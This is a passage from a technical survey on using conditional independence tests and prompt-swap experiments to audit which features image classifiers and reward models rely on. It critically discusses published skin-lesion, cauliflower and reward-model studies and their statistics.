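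The auditor can estimate how often the test would detect an effect of a given size by planting one. The auditor first shuffles the gaps among the prompts to remove any real dependence. The next step is to add 0.2, or the smallest shift worth finding, to the gap of every prompt that asks for a detailed answer, and run the test. Over many shuffles, the share of runs in which the test rejects estimates its power against that effect. If that share is only 15%, the test's failure to reject on the original scores is very weak evidence that no such effect exists.

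The auditor can measure false alarms in a similar way. Averaging each response's score over a fixed set of prompts gives a new score that depends on the response alone. The auditor can then run the conditional test on these averages, with the prompts and responses paired as before. Frequent rejections across repeated samples would show that the test is detecting regression errors or omissions in the response embedding. This negative control requires only more queries to the model.

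Some tests use only reward scores, not embeddings, so embedding dimension does not affect their power. In one, the auditor scores every response under every prompt and permutes the pairing. In another, the auditor compares each score gap before and after a context swap. If the question concerns one requirement, the auditor can replace the embedding with a single variable that records whether the prompt contains that requirement. This no longer searches for unexpected kinds of dependence, but it makes the sample size needed for a useful negative result much easier to calculate. A claim that the effect is negligible still needs an equivalence test.

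## Conditional independence audits of image classifiers

Since 2020, a computer vision group at Friedrich Schiller University Jena in Germany has used conditional independence tests to find out which features of a picture a trained classifier uses. A dermatologist might ask, for example, whether a skin-cancer classifier takes the asymmetry of a mole into account. Heat maps of important pixels cannot answer this, because asymmetry is not a region of the picture. Editing the picture is also awkward, because making a mole less symmetric changes its area and outline. For each test image, the Jena method needs only a measurement of the feature, the classifier's output and the true label, so it works without edited pictures or access to the network's weights.

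### The causal graph

*Determining the Relevance of Features for Deep Neural Networks* (Reimers, Runge and Denzler, 2020) begins with a diagram in which an arrow from one quantity to another means that the first helps determine the second.

- The true label, $Y$, has arrows to the training set and to the features of each new image. The diagram splits those features into the one of interest, $X$, and all features independent of $X$.
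- The training set has an arrow to the network's weights.
- The weights and some of the image's features have arrows to the prediction, $P$.

The test checks whether the causal diagram has an arrow from the feature $X$ to the prediction $P$. It relies on the philosopher Hans Reichenbach's principle that if two quantities are statistically dependent, then one causes the other or a third causes both. The prediction cannot cause the feature, because the network computes the prediction afterwards. The only common cause in the diagram is the true label $Y$, and conditioning on the label removes its influence. If $X$ and $P$ are still dependent given $Y$, the feature must therefore be a cause of the prediction. The null hypothesis is $X \perp\!\!\!\perp P \mid Y$, meaning that the feature and prediction are conditionally independent given the label.

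A toy experiment shows why the test conditions on the label. Reimers and colleagues trained a tiny network to tell noisy pictures of a box from noisy pictures of a cross. The network could search for only one pattern of 3 × 2 pixels. Seven such patterns occur in every box and in no cross, so any of them would have worked, and the researchers could see which one the network had learned. All seven were almost perfectly correlated with the output, with $r^2$ (the share of variance that a linear relationship explains) between 0.978 and 1. After conditioning on the label, only the learned pattern was still significantly correlated with the output. The p-values for the other six ranged from 0.38 to 0.98.

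This is about the easiest case of the problem, because pictures within a class differed only in random noise that was independent across pixels. In real pictures of the same class, features are usually related, because the camera, the lighting and the patient each affect several of them. The diagram omits these common causes.

Reimers and colleagues partly deal with this through their definition of relevance, under which a feature also counts as relevant if it contains another feature that the network uses. A later paper from the group, *Investigating Neural Network Training on a Feature Level using Conditional Independence* (Penzel, Reimers and colleagues, 2022), is more cautious about causes. It states that the method can show that the network uses some information contained in a feature, but not that changing the feature would change the prediction. For example, if a classifier responds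 to sun-damaged skin, which is more common in older patients, a test of age will reject conditional independence even if the classifier responds to no other sign of age.

### First results on photographs

Reimers and colleagues first tried the method on a classifier for MS COCO, a collection of everyday photographs with 80 kinds of labelled object. They used RCoT, the fast approximation to KCI, at a significance level of 0.001. The area an object covered was relevant for 73 of the 80 kinds. Two of the exceptions, toasters and hairdryers, appeared in fewer than 75 images each, compared with an average of 1,267. The researchers suggest that the network recognises these objects from their surroundings, but too little data could produce the same result.

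The photographs were randomly flipped left to right during training, so whether an object was on the left or the right should not have mattered. It mattered for one kind of object, the computer mouse, while whether the object was in the top or bottom half mattered for 25. Exact horizontal position mattered for 10 kinds, which is consistent with the flipping because a flip changes the side an object is on but not its distance from the centre.

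Next they studied a network that distinguishes white-crowned from white-throated sparrows. Bird guides recommend looking at the white throat markings and the yellow patches near the eyes. The researchers tested the area and colour of both on 120 images, and the smallest of the four p-values was 0.33. They concluded that none of the four features was relevant to the classifier.

I don't think the test can support that conclusion. With 120 images, even a simple linear test at the 5% level would miss a within-species correlation of 0.2 about 40% of the time. Conditioning on the species also removes the difference between the species, and a larger sample would not fix that. A classifier that checks only whether the throat is white would answer yes for every white-throated sparrow and no for every white-crowned sparrow, leaving no variation to test within either species. The test can detect that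 classifier only if its output also varies with the size or shade of the markings. The more reliably a feature indicates the label, the harder it is to show with this method that a network uses it.

### The skin-lesion audit

Reimers, Penzel and colleagues (2021) carried out a much larger audit in *Conditional dependence tests reveal the usage of ABCD rule features*. Dermatologists use the ABCD rule to recognise melanoma, a skin cancer, by scoring a mole's asymmetry, border, colours and dermoscopic structures (patterns visible under magnification). The researchers measured these four features automatically. They also measured four that a classifier should not rely on: the patient's age, sex and skin colour, and the coloured patches next to the mole in some photographs.

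Reimers and colleagues audited two designs. For the first, they trained three kinds of network to detect melanoma and the same three to detect seborrheic keratosis, a harmless growth. These networks classify many altered copies of each image, and the researchers combined the results in different ways to get nine melanoma outputs and six keratosis outputs. The second design was an ensemble of five smaller networks, a reduced version of the system that won a 2019 competition. It had eight outputs, one per diagnosis. In a supplement, they report an area under the ROC curve for melanoma of between 0.85 and 0.89 for the separate networks and 0.80 for the ensemble.

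Each feature went through three tests at a level of 0.01:

- **Partial correlation** subtracts the class mean from the feature and from the output, computes $r^2$ between the two sets of residuals, and compares it with 1,000 shuffles. It detects only linear relationships.
- **The fast conditional independence test (FCIT)** checks whether one variable helps a decision tree to predict the other. The researchers note that it has known failure cases and is not a dependence test in the mathematical sense.
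- **HSIC** uses the same residuals and also shuffles them, but can detect nonlinear relationships. Because it needs large matrices, the researchers ran it on a random 1,000 images.

They counted a feature as used if at least two of the three tests rejected. Their table of results gives these counts:

| Feature | Melanoma outputs (of 9) | Keratosis outputs (of 6) | Ensemble outputs (of 8) |
|---|---|---|---|
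| Asymmetry | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Border | 9 | 0 | 6 |
| Colour | 3 | 0 | 3 |
| Dermoscopic structures | 0 | 3 | 1 |
| Age | 9 | 6 | 5 |
| Sex | 3 | 0 | 1 |
| Skin colour | 2 | 6 | 6 |
| Coloured patches | 9 | 5 | 8 |

The counts overstate the evidence because the 23 outputs do not come from 23 separate classifiers. For example, the three melanoma outputs that used colour all came from the same kind of network, with its predictions combined in three ways.

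The asymmetry result also reverses an earlier one. In 2020 the group tested shape symmetry on a classifier of the first design and found that it mattered for keratosis (p = 0.022) but not for melanoma (p = 0.63). The later audit used different images, different tests and a stricter significance level, under which p = 0.022 would not have been significant. Either result may be right for its own network and images, but the contrast is a reason not to put much weight on any single result.

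Some of the measurements are indirect. For skin colour, the researchers took a square of ten by ten pixels from the top left corner of each photograph and computed the main direction in which these squares varied. Low values along this direction went with lighter skin, but the measure could also respond to lighting. The test for coloured patches has a similar problem. More than 9,000 of its 10,000 images came from one study of moles in children, and every image with a patch was benign. A network that recognised the study's photographs by something other than the patches might also fail the test.

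### Counting false alarms on negative controls

The audit included four negative controls, features that a classifier should have little or no reason to use:

- the mole's orientation in the picture;
- its symmetry about a randomly chosen axis;
- the image's number in the archive;
- the digit that a classifier of handwritten numbers assigns to the mole's outline.

Each test ran 92 times, once for each pairing of the 23 outputs with the four controls. At a significance level of 0.01, a valid test should reject about once in 92 runs if none of the controls is related to the outputs.

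| Control | Partial correlation | FCIT | HSIC |
|---|---|---|---|
| Orientation | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Random symmetry | 0 | 1 | 5 |
| Image number | 1 | 3 | 5 |
| Digit | 0 | 0 | 2 |
| Total of 92 | 1 (1.1%) | 4 (4.3%) | 12 (13.0%) |

HSIC rejected 13 times as often as its nominal level. The 92 runs were not independent, since related networks saw the same images, but that alone is unlikely to explain so large an excess. With independent runs, the chance of 12 or more false alarms would be below one in a billion. The majority vote helped, flagging three of the 92 cases according to the table, although the paper's text gives the number as two.

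Some of these rejections may be correct. A round mole is symmetric about any axis, so random symmetry contains some of the same information as the asymmetry feature. Four of HSIC's five rejections for random symmetry were for melanoma outputs, all of which appeared to use asymmetry. The archive numbers are also informative, because images from one source have consecutive numbers.

Orientation is the cleanest control, and no test rejected it in 23 runs. That is only weak evidence of a low false-alarm rate. Even if the runs were independent, a test with a 12% false-alarm rate would produce no rejections about one time in twenty.

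The high count for HSIC affects how to interpret the result for dermoscopic structures. HSIC rejected conditional independence for 20 of the 23 outputs, and partial correlation for only four. Reimers and colleagues infer that a mole with many structures is harder to classify but not more likely to belong to any particular class. This is possible, and the HSIC rejection rate is far higher than on the controls, but a flaw in how they shuffled the data could produce the same pattern.

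### Why subtracting class means is not enough

For partial correlation and HSIC, the researchers subtracted class means and then shuffled the residuals across classes. Subtracting the means removes differences in average between classes but leaves differences in spread. Suppose half of the images show malignant moles and half benign ones. In malignant images, two independent coin flips determine whether the feature and the score each lie 1 above or 1 below their class mean. In benign images, the distance is 0.1 instead of 1. The feature and the score are then independent within each class, so the null hypothesis is true.

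In the real data, however, large deviations in the feature and the score always occur together, because both occur only in malignant images. Shuffling everything together breaks this pattern, so with enough images HSIC will nearly always reject, as in Shah and Peters' example of dependent residuals.

Partial correlation has a milder version of the problem. The covariance of the residuals is zero on average, but its chance variation is about 1.4 times as large in the real data as in the shuffles. In large samples, a test at the 1% level would therefore give a false alarm about 6.6% of the time. If only 10% of the images were malignant, the false alarm rate would be about 37%. Partial correlation rejected only once on the actual controls, so the differences in spread were probably less extreme there.

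Shuffling residuals only within each class solves this, because malignant residuals then stay with malignant images. The permutation test keeps its usual guarantee if the images within each class are exchangeable. Shah and Peters' impossibility theorem does not apply here, because a diagnosis has only a few possible values. Within-class shuffling still cannot rule out common causes other than the label, such as the hospital or the camera.

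### Feature use during training

In their 2022 study, Penzel and colleagues shuffled within classes for HSIC. They replaced partial correlation and FCIT with RCoT and a nearest-neighbour estimate of conditional mutual information, because they considered neither of the original two strictly a test of conditional independence. They again took a majority vote, but repeated the tests throughout training to see which features a network starts or stops using.

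Their first network had 100 inputs, of which only two helped with the task. Before training, the vote flagged 26 of them. After about 13 rounds of training it flagged three, and after 45 rounds only the two useful ones. A network with random weights responds at least slightly to nearly every input, so an input counts as "used" here only if these tests can detect its use with 1,000 examples.

In a second experiment, with handwritten digits, the nearest-neighbour test flagged nearly every feature throughout training. The other two tests flagged far fewer, and Penzel and colleagues treat the result as a failure of the nearest-neighbour test.

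They then trained two copies of a melanoma classifier on more than 33,000 images, one starting from random weights and one from weights pretrained on everyday photographs. Both used about 60% of the twelve features from the 2021 audit, including all four bias features. The pretrained network relied more on the mole's border, and the other more on dermoscopic structures. Both relied heavily on colour, which only six of the 23 outputs in the earlier audit had appeared to use. Both also used the image number, most likely because it reveals which collection an image came from.

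A year later, the same group (Penzel, Kierdorf and colleagues, 2023) audited networks that predict from drone photographs whether a cauliflower is ready to harvest. In *Analyzing the Behavior of Cauliflower Harvest-Readiness Models by Investigating Feature Relevances*, they tested eight features on 194 images. The main network used the diameter of the cauliflower's head, as a farmer would, but also the brightness of the photograph and the date. As a check, they ran the same tests on a network that had never trained on cauliflowers and found no evidence that it used any of the features.

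According to the tests, an adjusted version of the main network used brightness and diameter but not the date. The researchers also plotted each output against each feature within each class. Both versions gave higher scores on later dates, though the trend was weaker in the adjusted version, so the different test results for date do not mean that one network used it and the other ignored it. Date and brightness were also related because the weather differed between recording days, so a network that responded only to brightness could have failed the test for date.

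### Changing the picture

By 2025 the group was changing features directly. In *Towards Locally Explaining Prediction Behavior via Gradual Interventions and Measuring Property Gradients*, Penzel and Denzler (2025) object that the earlier test gives only a yes-or-no answer. They change one property of an image in small steps and measure the average absolute change in the output per step. A score of 0.01 means the output moves by one percentage point per step on average. A permutation test then shuffles the outputs among the steps to check whether the changes are systematic.

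In one experiment, an image-editing model gradually darkened either the fur or the background in a picture of a dog. Three networks had learned to tell cats from dogs: one from ordinary pictures, one from dark cats and light dogs, and one from light cats and dark dogs.

| Training pictures | Score for fur | Score for background | Darker fur flips the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.0099 | 0.00060 | no |
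| Dark cats, light dogs | 0.0109 | 0.00006 | yes |
| Light cats, dark dogs | 0.0110 | 0.00013 | yes |

All six scores were significant at the 1% level, including one of 0.00006, which is too small to matter in practice. The ordinary network's score for fur is only about 10% lower than the biased networks', so the average change also fails to separate them, whereas the flips do. This is another reason to report flip rates for reward models.

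Penzel and Denzler also pasted coloured patches into photographs of melanomas. They tested four kinds of network, each trained once on data in which half of the benign moles had patches and once on data without patches. The networks trained with patches had scores 9 to about 500 times as high as those of their counterparts. One of them, a ResNet18, switched on average from "melanoma" to "healthy" as the patches appeared. This is direct evidence that such training data can teach a network to rely on patches. It makes the patch result of the 2021 audit more believable, although the networks were different and the test used only ten photographs.

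### Testing named concepts by betting

A feature such as asymmetry needs its own measuring program. Vision-language models offer a shortcut, because they convert both pictures and words into vectors in the same space. The similarity between a picture's vector and the vector for "stripes" then serves as a measure of how stripy the picture is. Teneggi and Sulam (2024), in *I Bet You Did Not Mean That*, use such measurements to test whether a classifier's output depends on a concept that the user names. They test three null hypotheses:

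- Over a population of images, the output is independent of the concept.
- Over the same population, the output is independent of the concept given all the other concepts on the user's list.
- For one particular image, adding the concept to a set of known concepts does not change the distribution of the output.

The second hypothesis conditions on other concepts instead of the true label, which the Jena group used. For example, "stick" may appear with "dog" in photographs but add no information about the output once "tail" and "paws" are known.

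All three tests work by betting. To test the first hypothesis, the auditor takes two new images and swaps their concept measurements, creating two artificial pairs of concept and output to compare with the two real ones. A function fitted to earlier images scores how typical each pair is of the real data. The payoff is positive if the real pairs score higher than the artificial ones and negative if they score lower. If concept and output are independent, both outcomes are equally likely, so the bet is fair, and the auditor can reject independence at the usual 5% level once the initial stake has grown 20-fold.

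To test the second hypothesis, the auditor redraws the concept from its distribution given the other concepts, as in a conditional randomisation test. To test the third, the auditor generates image vectors that match the known concepts, with and without the additional concept, and runs the classifier on them.

Testing many concepts requires a correction. With 20 concepts and a target of at most 5% false discoveries on average, the first rejection requires 400 times the stake, the second 200 times and the third 133 times. Teneggi and Sulam rank concepts by how quickly their tests reject, because stronger dependence tends to lead to earlier rejection, but they have no guarantee for the rejection times.

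They tested 20 concepts for each of ten animal species, using photographs and eight vision-language models. Half of the concepts were present in the species and half were absent. They then compared each method's ten highest-ranked concepts with the ten that were present. The F1 score, which combines the share of selected concepts that are present with the share of present concepts that are selected, was 0.65 for the first test and 0.57 for the second. An established method, which fits a simple linear model to the concepts, scored 0.53. On individual photographs of birds, with human annotations as the concept measurements, the third test scored up to 0.93.

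These scores measure how closely the test's results match people's judgements of what is in the picture, which is only a rough guide to what a model uses. A model could recognise a zebra by its background, and a test that correctly detected this would score lower.

The guarantees also assume that the auditor can draw from the right conditional distributions, which Teneggi and Sulam had to estimate for real images. Even a perfect test would establish only statistical dependence. Teneggi and Sulam prove that a linear classifier's output can depend statistically on a concept when moving the image vector in the concept's direction does not change the output. For the same reason, *Visual concept ranking uncovers medical shortcuts used by large multimodal models* (2026) criticises audits that correlate visual features with a medical model's outputs. Such an audit can flag a shortcut even if adding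 it to an image or removing it would not change the diagnosis.

### Conditioning on both the label and other concepts

For each concept, *ICON decomposition* (Rane, Simnacher and colleagues, 2026) conditions on the true outcome and all the other concepts together. It estimates the share of variation in each network layer's activity that each concept explains, and the share that no listed concept explains. It gives an effect size instead of a p-value and detects mainly linear relationships.

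Their negative controls are better than the 2021 controls because they planted the features themselves. They added a microscope lens to some photographs of melanomas, trained ten networks with different proportions of altered images, and audited all ten. In the last layer, ICON's share for the lens rose from about 0% for the network trained without altered images to 43% for the one trained with the highest proportion of them.

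They then audited the network that had never seen the lens on datasets in which the correlation between lens and melanoma rose from 0.30 to 0.94. The lens's share of the total importance, as measured by ICON, stayed below 1% in the last two layers. A linear probe, which measures how well one can predict the lens from a layer's activity, put it as high as 12%. An experiment with a timestamp that no network had seen in training gave similar results.

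A network can respond to a feature that was absent from its training data, because an unfamiliar object can disturb its output. In Penzel and Denzler's experiment, networks trained without patches still responded to them slightly.

Rane and colleagues also simulated images for which they could calculate each concept's true importance by intervening. ICON was clearly more accurate than seven other methods in the inner layers. For the final output, which is a single number, an ordinary regression on all the concepts did slightly better than ICON, with an error of 0.14 against 0.15. A reward model's score is also a single number, so an auditor may not need the more complicated method.

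All of these audits require someone to name the features first. *Localising Shortcut Learning in Pixel Space via Ordinal Scoring Correlations* (2025) presents an alternative that needs no annotated shortcuts and gives p-values for a whole dataset, along with the image regions involved. It would not find a shortcut such as a patient's age, which does not correspond to a particular image region.

### From image labels to human preferences

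A Jena-style audit of a reward model would replace the classifier's output with the gap between two responses' scores, and the image feature with some feature of the prompt. The human preference would naturally replace the true label, but conditioning on it can create dependence where there was none.

The reason is that the arrows in preference data point the other way. In the Jena diagram, the label comes first and helps determine the image's features. In preference data, the prompt and the responses come first and determine which response people prefer. Suppose each prompt asks for either detail or brevity, and the long response is either accurate or inaccurate, with all four combinations equally likely. People prefer the long response if the prompt asks for detail or the long response is accurate. The reward model's score depends only on accuracy, not on the prompt.

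| Request | Long response | People prefer | Model's gap, long minus short |
|---|---|---|---|
| detail | accurate | long | +1 |
| detail | inaccurate | long | −1 |
| brevity | accurate | long | +1 |
| brevity | inaccurate | short | −1 |

Across all four rows, the gap is independent of the request. But among the three rows in which people prefer the long response, the gap is always +1 when the request is for brevity and +1 only half the time when it is for detail. A correct test of conditional independence given the preference would therefore reject independence, and the auditor would wrongly conclude that the model uses the request. The auditor can also make the opposite error. If people always prefer the requested length, the preference determines the request, so the test cannot detect whether the model uses the request, as with the sparrows' throats.

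The auditor should instead condition on whatever influences both the prompt and the responses, such as the topic, the source of the data and the system that wrote the responses, and shuffle only within groups that share them. This is unnecessary if the auditor assigns the requests at random. Conditioning on the preference makes sense for a different question, such as whether the model favours polite responses more than the human verdicts explain.

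It is also better to use a feature that measures whether the response matches the request, because a request's effects on the scores of long and short responses can cancel out. A program can check this for length, language or format. Less concrete requirements need a human or a language model as judge, and if the judge and the reward model both overrate confident prose, their shared errors will look like dependence.

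An audit must also separate the effect of matching from the effects of the response's own qualities. If 80% of prompts ask for detail, long responses match more often than short ones, and a model that rewards only length will appear to reward matching. Comparing responses only within groups of similar length removes this effect. The Length rule then gives every response in a group the same score, while the Request rule still scores matching responses higher.

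The auditor can use information that the reward model never receives, such as the date of the conversation or the user's country, as a negative control. The image numbers played this role in the skin-lesion audits, since the networks received only the pictures. If a test rejects for such a field more often than its significance level allows, either the test is invalid or the field is related to something the model does receive. In both cases, a rejection for a feature of the prompt would not be enough to show that the model uses the prompt.

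## Reward models given a missing or mismatched prompt

An auditor who can query a reward model can score one response under several prompts and compare the scores. Since 2025, researchers have done this by removing the prompt, replacing it with another or editing a detail in it. Removing the prompt shows whether it contains information that the model cannot get from the response, while supplying a wrong prompt shows whether the model compares the response with the prompt.

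### Changing the question in maths problems

*Reward Models Identify Consistency, Not Causality* (Xu, Dong and colleagues, 2025) covers reward models for mathematics, which estimate the probability that a solution is correct. In the main experiment, a small language model wrote 32 solutions to each question, and a reward model with 1.5 billion parameters scored them. The researchers then measured the absolute change in score when they removed the question, swapped questions between solutions, or replaced the numbers in the question with random ones. In other runs they deleted the first half of the solution, the second half, or everything except the final answer.

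Of the three changes to the question, removing it changed the scores least on all four benchmarks. Swapping it had a moderate effect, and altering its numbers had the largest, especially on GSM8K, a set of school word problems. Removing the question also generally changed the scores less than deleting parts of the solution did. Xu and colleagues conclude that reward models mainly assess whether a solution is coherent, and that understanding the question matters less than people assume.

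They also used four reward models to pick the best of several candidate solutions, 16 for the two Skywork models and 8 for the two Llama models. The table shows the percentage of questions answered correctly, averaged over four benchmarks.

| Reward model | No selection | Right question | Question removed | Questions swapped |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Skywork, 1.5B | 64.4 | 66.5 | 66.1 | 65.4 |
| Skywork, 7B | 64.4 | 67.4 | 67.2 | 64.7 |
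| Llama, 8B, scores whole solutions | 24.8 | 35.2 | 32.2 | 24.0 |
| Llama, 8B, scores each step | 24.8 | 33.0 | 31.1 | 23.2 |

The drop from 66.5 to 66.1 is about a fifth of the 2.1 points that selection had added. The question clearly helped with the two Llama models, where removing it eliminated 3.0 of the 10.4 points added by selection in one case and 1.9 of 8.2 in the other.

### Why removing the question may change little

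A solution often restates its question. Take "The train covers 180 km in 3 hours, so its average speed is 180/3 = 60 km/h." Anyone can work out the question from this and check the answer. Without the question, a model that estimated correctness perfectly would average over all the questions $X$ that could have led to the solution $y$:

$$r(\text{no question}, y) = E[\,r(X, y) \mid Y = y\,].$$

If the solution nearly determines the question, this average is close to the original score. Removing the question would then have little effect on the score from either a perfect model or one that ignores questions, so the small changes that Xu and colleagues found could come from either. Inputs without a question are also unfamiliar to the model, which raises the same extrapolation problem as shuffled inputs.

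Altering the numbers is more informative. Changing the distance in the question to 240 km makes the solution wrong, so a perfect model's score should fall from near 1 to near 0. The score of a model that ignores questions would not change. The large changes therefore show that the model uses the numbers in the question, but not that it uses them correctly, because an absolute change does not show whether the score of a previously correct solution fell.

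The results with swapped questions are harder to interpret. Every candidate is wrong under another question, so a model that uses the question should select solutions that were right for the original one no more often than chance. The three larger models roughly did this. The smallest model kept about half of its gain, which supports the view that it scores solutions partly without regard to the question. Swapping the whole question also changed its scores less than altering the numbers did, although both changes make a correct solution wrong. But the experiments on score changes and rank correlations used only this model, so the conclusion that questions matter little is based largely on the weakest of the four.

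If candidates for the same question are paired with different wrong questions, each score gets its own prompt-dependent offset. Those offsets could change the ranking even if the model's preferences did not depend on the question at all. Giving all candidates the same wrong question avoids this.

### Reward gaps under random prompts

Mao and colleagues examined QRM-Llama3-8B, a reward model trained on preferences. They took response pairs from two of its training datasets and computed each pair's reward gap under its own prompt and under randomly sampled prompts. The gaps under random prompts stayed centred near their original values. Mao and colleagues conclude that the gap depends mostly on the responses, and that the model may score the wrong response higher when it is given a new combination of prompt and responses.

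A reward model that uses the prompt can still show the same score gap between two responses when the prompt is replaced with a random one, because the random prompt usually makes both responses irrelevant. Suppose two answers to a question about Australia's capital score 5 and 3. Under a question about cooking pasta, they score −2 and −4. The gap is 2 in both cases, but the model has lowered both scores by 7 because neither answer is about pasta. An auditor could detect this by adding a pasta answer and checking whether it wins under the pasta question and loses under the Australia question.

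It is also unclear what the reward gap between two irrelevant answers should be. A fluent, accurate answer to the wrong question might reasonably score higher than a garbled one. The finding by Mao and colleagues is therefore strongest as evidence about response qualities that persist across prompts.

### Splitting a gap into prompt-free and prompt-related parts

Mao and colleagues turn this comparison into a way of dividing any reward gap in two. For a given pair of responses, let $\Delta(x)$ be the gap under prompt $x$. They write

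$$\Delta(x) = d + e(x),$$

where $d$, the prompt-free gap, is the same for every prompt, and $e(x)$, the prompt-related gap, varies. Many values of $d$ would satisfy this equation. They choose the one for which the prompt-related part favours neither response on average:

$$E\big[\sigma(\Delta(x) - d)\big] = \tfrac{1}{2}.$$

The average is over the prompts that could have produced these two responses. Because $\sigma$ lies between 0 and 1, one prompt with a very large gap cannot dominate the result, as it could in a plain average of the gaps.

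The derivation uses mutual information. Each gap defines a random preference label that equals 1 with probability $\sigma(\text{gap})$. Mao and colleagues require the label from the prompt-related part to carry no information about the model's average preference across prompts. They also require the label from the prompt-free part to carry no information specific to the prompt. This second condition holds automatically when $d$ depends only on the responses.

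These two conditions also allow a useless split, with an infinite prompt-related gap and an infinite prompt-free gap of the opposite sign. Both labels are then constant and carry no information. To exclude this case, Mao and colleagues maximise the entropy of the prompt-related label, which is highest when the label is equally likely to be 0 or 1. They prove that the equation for $d$ gives an optimal solution.

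The entropy and information conditions also allow other solutions. Because they apply to the whole dataset, the prompt-related part could favour the first response in some pairs and the second in others, as long as these preferences balance across the dataset. Requiring a balance within every pair is sensible, but it is not necessary to meet the information conditions.

The left side of the equation falls steadily as $d$ rises, so $d$ is easy to find by binary search. The search starts with an interval that must contain $d$ and tries its midpoint. If the average is above 1/2, $d$ must be larger, so the search keeps the upper half of the interval. Otherwise, it keeps the lower half.

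Sampling directly from the prompts that could have produced a response pair is difficult, so Mao and colleagues use importance sampling, drawing prompts from the whole dataset and weighting each one by the probability of the two responses given that prompt. If a language model with accessible parameters generated the responses, they can calculate this probability by multiplying the model's token probabilities. For other datasets, they give the pair's own prompt a fixed weight $p$ and divide the remaining $1-p$ equally among the other sampled prompts.

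Suppose a long and a short explanation of photosynthesis have a gap of 3, long minus short, under their own prompt, which asks for detail. The gap is 1 under a prompt that does not mention length and −1 under a prompt that asks for brevity. With $p = 1/2$, the other two prompts each get a weight of 1/4, and the equation is

$$\tfrac12\sigma(3-d) + \tfrac14\sigma(1-d) + \tfrac14\sigma(-1-d) = \tfrac12.$$

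If all scores lie between −4 and 4, the search starts with $d$ between −8 and 8. At $d=0$ the left side is 0.73, so $d$ must be larger. The left side is 0.15 at $d=4$, 0.44 at $d=2$ and 0.60 at $d=1$. So $d$ lies between 1 and 2, and further steps give $d=1.65$. The prompt-related gaps are then 1.35, −0.65 and −2.65.

Changing $p$ changes the split, even though the model and its scores stay the same:

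| Weight on the pair's own prompt | Prompt-free gap | Prompt-related gap under that prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 1/3 | 1.00 | 2.00 |
| 1/2 | 1.65 | 1.35 |
| 0.8 | 2.59 | 0.41 |
| 1 | 3.00 | 0.00 |

When only one prompt has any weight, as with responses that occur with only one prompt, the entire gap counts as prompt-free, whatever the model does. Mao and colleagues call this a pessimistic estimate. Exact probabilities can lead to the same result, because a detailed answer about photosynthesis is extremely unlikely under a prompt about anything else. The split can help compare response pairs within a dataset, but the size of the prompt-free part is not an absolute measure of how much a model ignores its prompts.

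### Using the split in training

Mao and colleagues use the split to decide which examples to train on. At each step they compute the prompt-free gap for a batch of pairs, which is the prompt-free reward of the preferred response minus that of the rejected one. They train on the pairs with small gaps and return those with large gaps to the dataset, each a limited number of times. A large gap means that the responses alone predict the label, so further training on that pair could strengthen a shortcut. A negative gap means that the rejected response has the higher prompt-free reward, so training on the pair should weaken the shortcut.

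The method raised the average RewardBench score on both constructed datasets. On the length-biased one, the score rose from 50.6 with ordinary training to 55.8. On the one with contradictory pairs, it rose by 5.2 points to 51.6, nearly matching a model trained without the added pairs. In plots of the two parts during training, prompt-free preferences also grew less than under ordinary training.

They then trained larger models on 300,000 ordinary preference pairs. The second baseline was RRM, which adds artificially mismatched prompts and responses to the training data.

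| Starting model | Ordinary training | RRM | Training guided by the split |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama, 8B | 0.72 | 0.77 | 0.82 |
| Mistral, 7B | 0.66 | 0.70 | 0.75 |

These are average RewardBench accuracies, so they show that the models became more accurate but don't directly show that they relied more on prompts. The model often also misjudges pairs with small or negative prompt-free gaps, and focusing training on mistakes can improve accuracy without increasing reliance on prompts. A comparison with training on pairs with small total gaps would help separate these explanations.

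### Training a model to favour responses that reveal their prompt

Mismatches can also come from changing the response while keeping the prompt. Lu, Yang and colleagues (2026) use such tests in *Robust Reward Modeling for Large Language Models via Causal Decomposition* on a reward model they train to favour responses closely tied to the prompt. Their method, CARP, begins with a decoder that predicts a prompt's embedding from a response. The decoder's squared error, $s$, is low when the response reveals what the prompt was about.

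They trained the decoder on 20,000 prompts with four responses each. Different responses to the same prompt share its subject but vary in length and tone, so the decoder should learn to rely on the subject. To check this, they had a language model rewrite 300 preferred responses to be longer or more flattering. The decoder's error was lower for the original than for the rewrite in 87.7% of cases, compared with 79.3% when it was trained on only one response per prompt.

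Reward training then adds the difference in errors to the usual loss, with $c$ for the preferred response, $r$ for the rejected one and $k$ for the strength of the adjustment:

$$-\log \sigma\big(r_c - r_r + k(s_c - s_r)\big).$$

The best-fitting reward equals the ordinary one minus $k\,s$, so the model penalises responses from which the prompt is hard to recover. *Factored Causal Representation Learning for Robust Reward Modeling in RLHF* instead splits the reward model's internal representation in two and discourages information about reward in the part reserved for irrelevant features.

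CARP's theory assumes that features such as length are independent of the prompt's intention, an assumption that fails when the prompt asks for a particular length. The penalty may also favour a response that just repeats the question. Lu and colleagues acknowledge that the penalty can favour answers that are on topic but false, and that refusals of harmful requests can look off topic. They switch off the adjustment when the preferred response has a much larger error than the rejected one.

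Overall accuracy on RewardBench rose from 83.2% to 86.8% for the nine-billion-parameter model, but its safety score fell from 89.7% to 88.2%. For the two-billion-parameter model, overall accuracy rose from 72.5% to 74.5%, below RRM's 75.5%.

The most relevant test compared two lengthened versions of a good response, one of which drifted slightly off topic. The ordinary nine-billion-parameter model preferred the on-topic version 50.0% of the time, no better than chance, while CARP preferred it 64.2% of the time. If the test used about 100 pairs, the difference is roughly twice its standard error, so the improvement is probably real but its size is very uncertain. The ordinary model's result is striking because the prompt was correct and a real chatbot might drift in the same way.

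The decoder did no better than chance at telling preferred from rejected responses, choosing correctly 48.7% of the time. Lu and colleagues take this as a sign that the decoder supplies information that human labels lack. It also means that, on those pairs, closeness to the prompt, as the decoder measures it, barely predicted which response people preferred. Both responses in a typical pair are presumably on topic, so the signal would be more useful for detecting drift than for choosing between two relevant answers.

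Lu and colleagues report one p-value, for the correlation between decoder error and response length ($r = 0.0095$, $p = 0.76$). They give a sample size of 100, which would make $p$ about 0.93. The reported value fits a sample of about 1,000. With either sample size, decoder error could still depend on length nonlinearly.

### Switching between two questions with known answers

Yu, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *LongR*, describe a cleaner context swap. They train language models to answer questions about long documents and reward them for quoting useful passages. A second language model, whose weights stay fixed, supplies the reward. Let $L(s)$ be the average negative log-probability per token that this model assigns to a quotation $s$ on its own, and $L(s \mid x, c)$ the same quantity given the question $x$ and the document $c$. The reward is

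$$1 - \frac{L(s \mid x, c)}{L(s)}.$$

If the document and question reduce this quantity from 4 to 0.4, the reward is 0.9.

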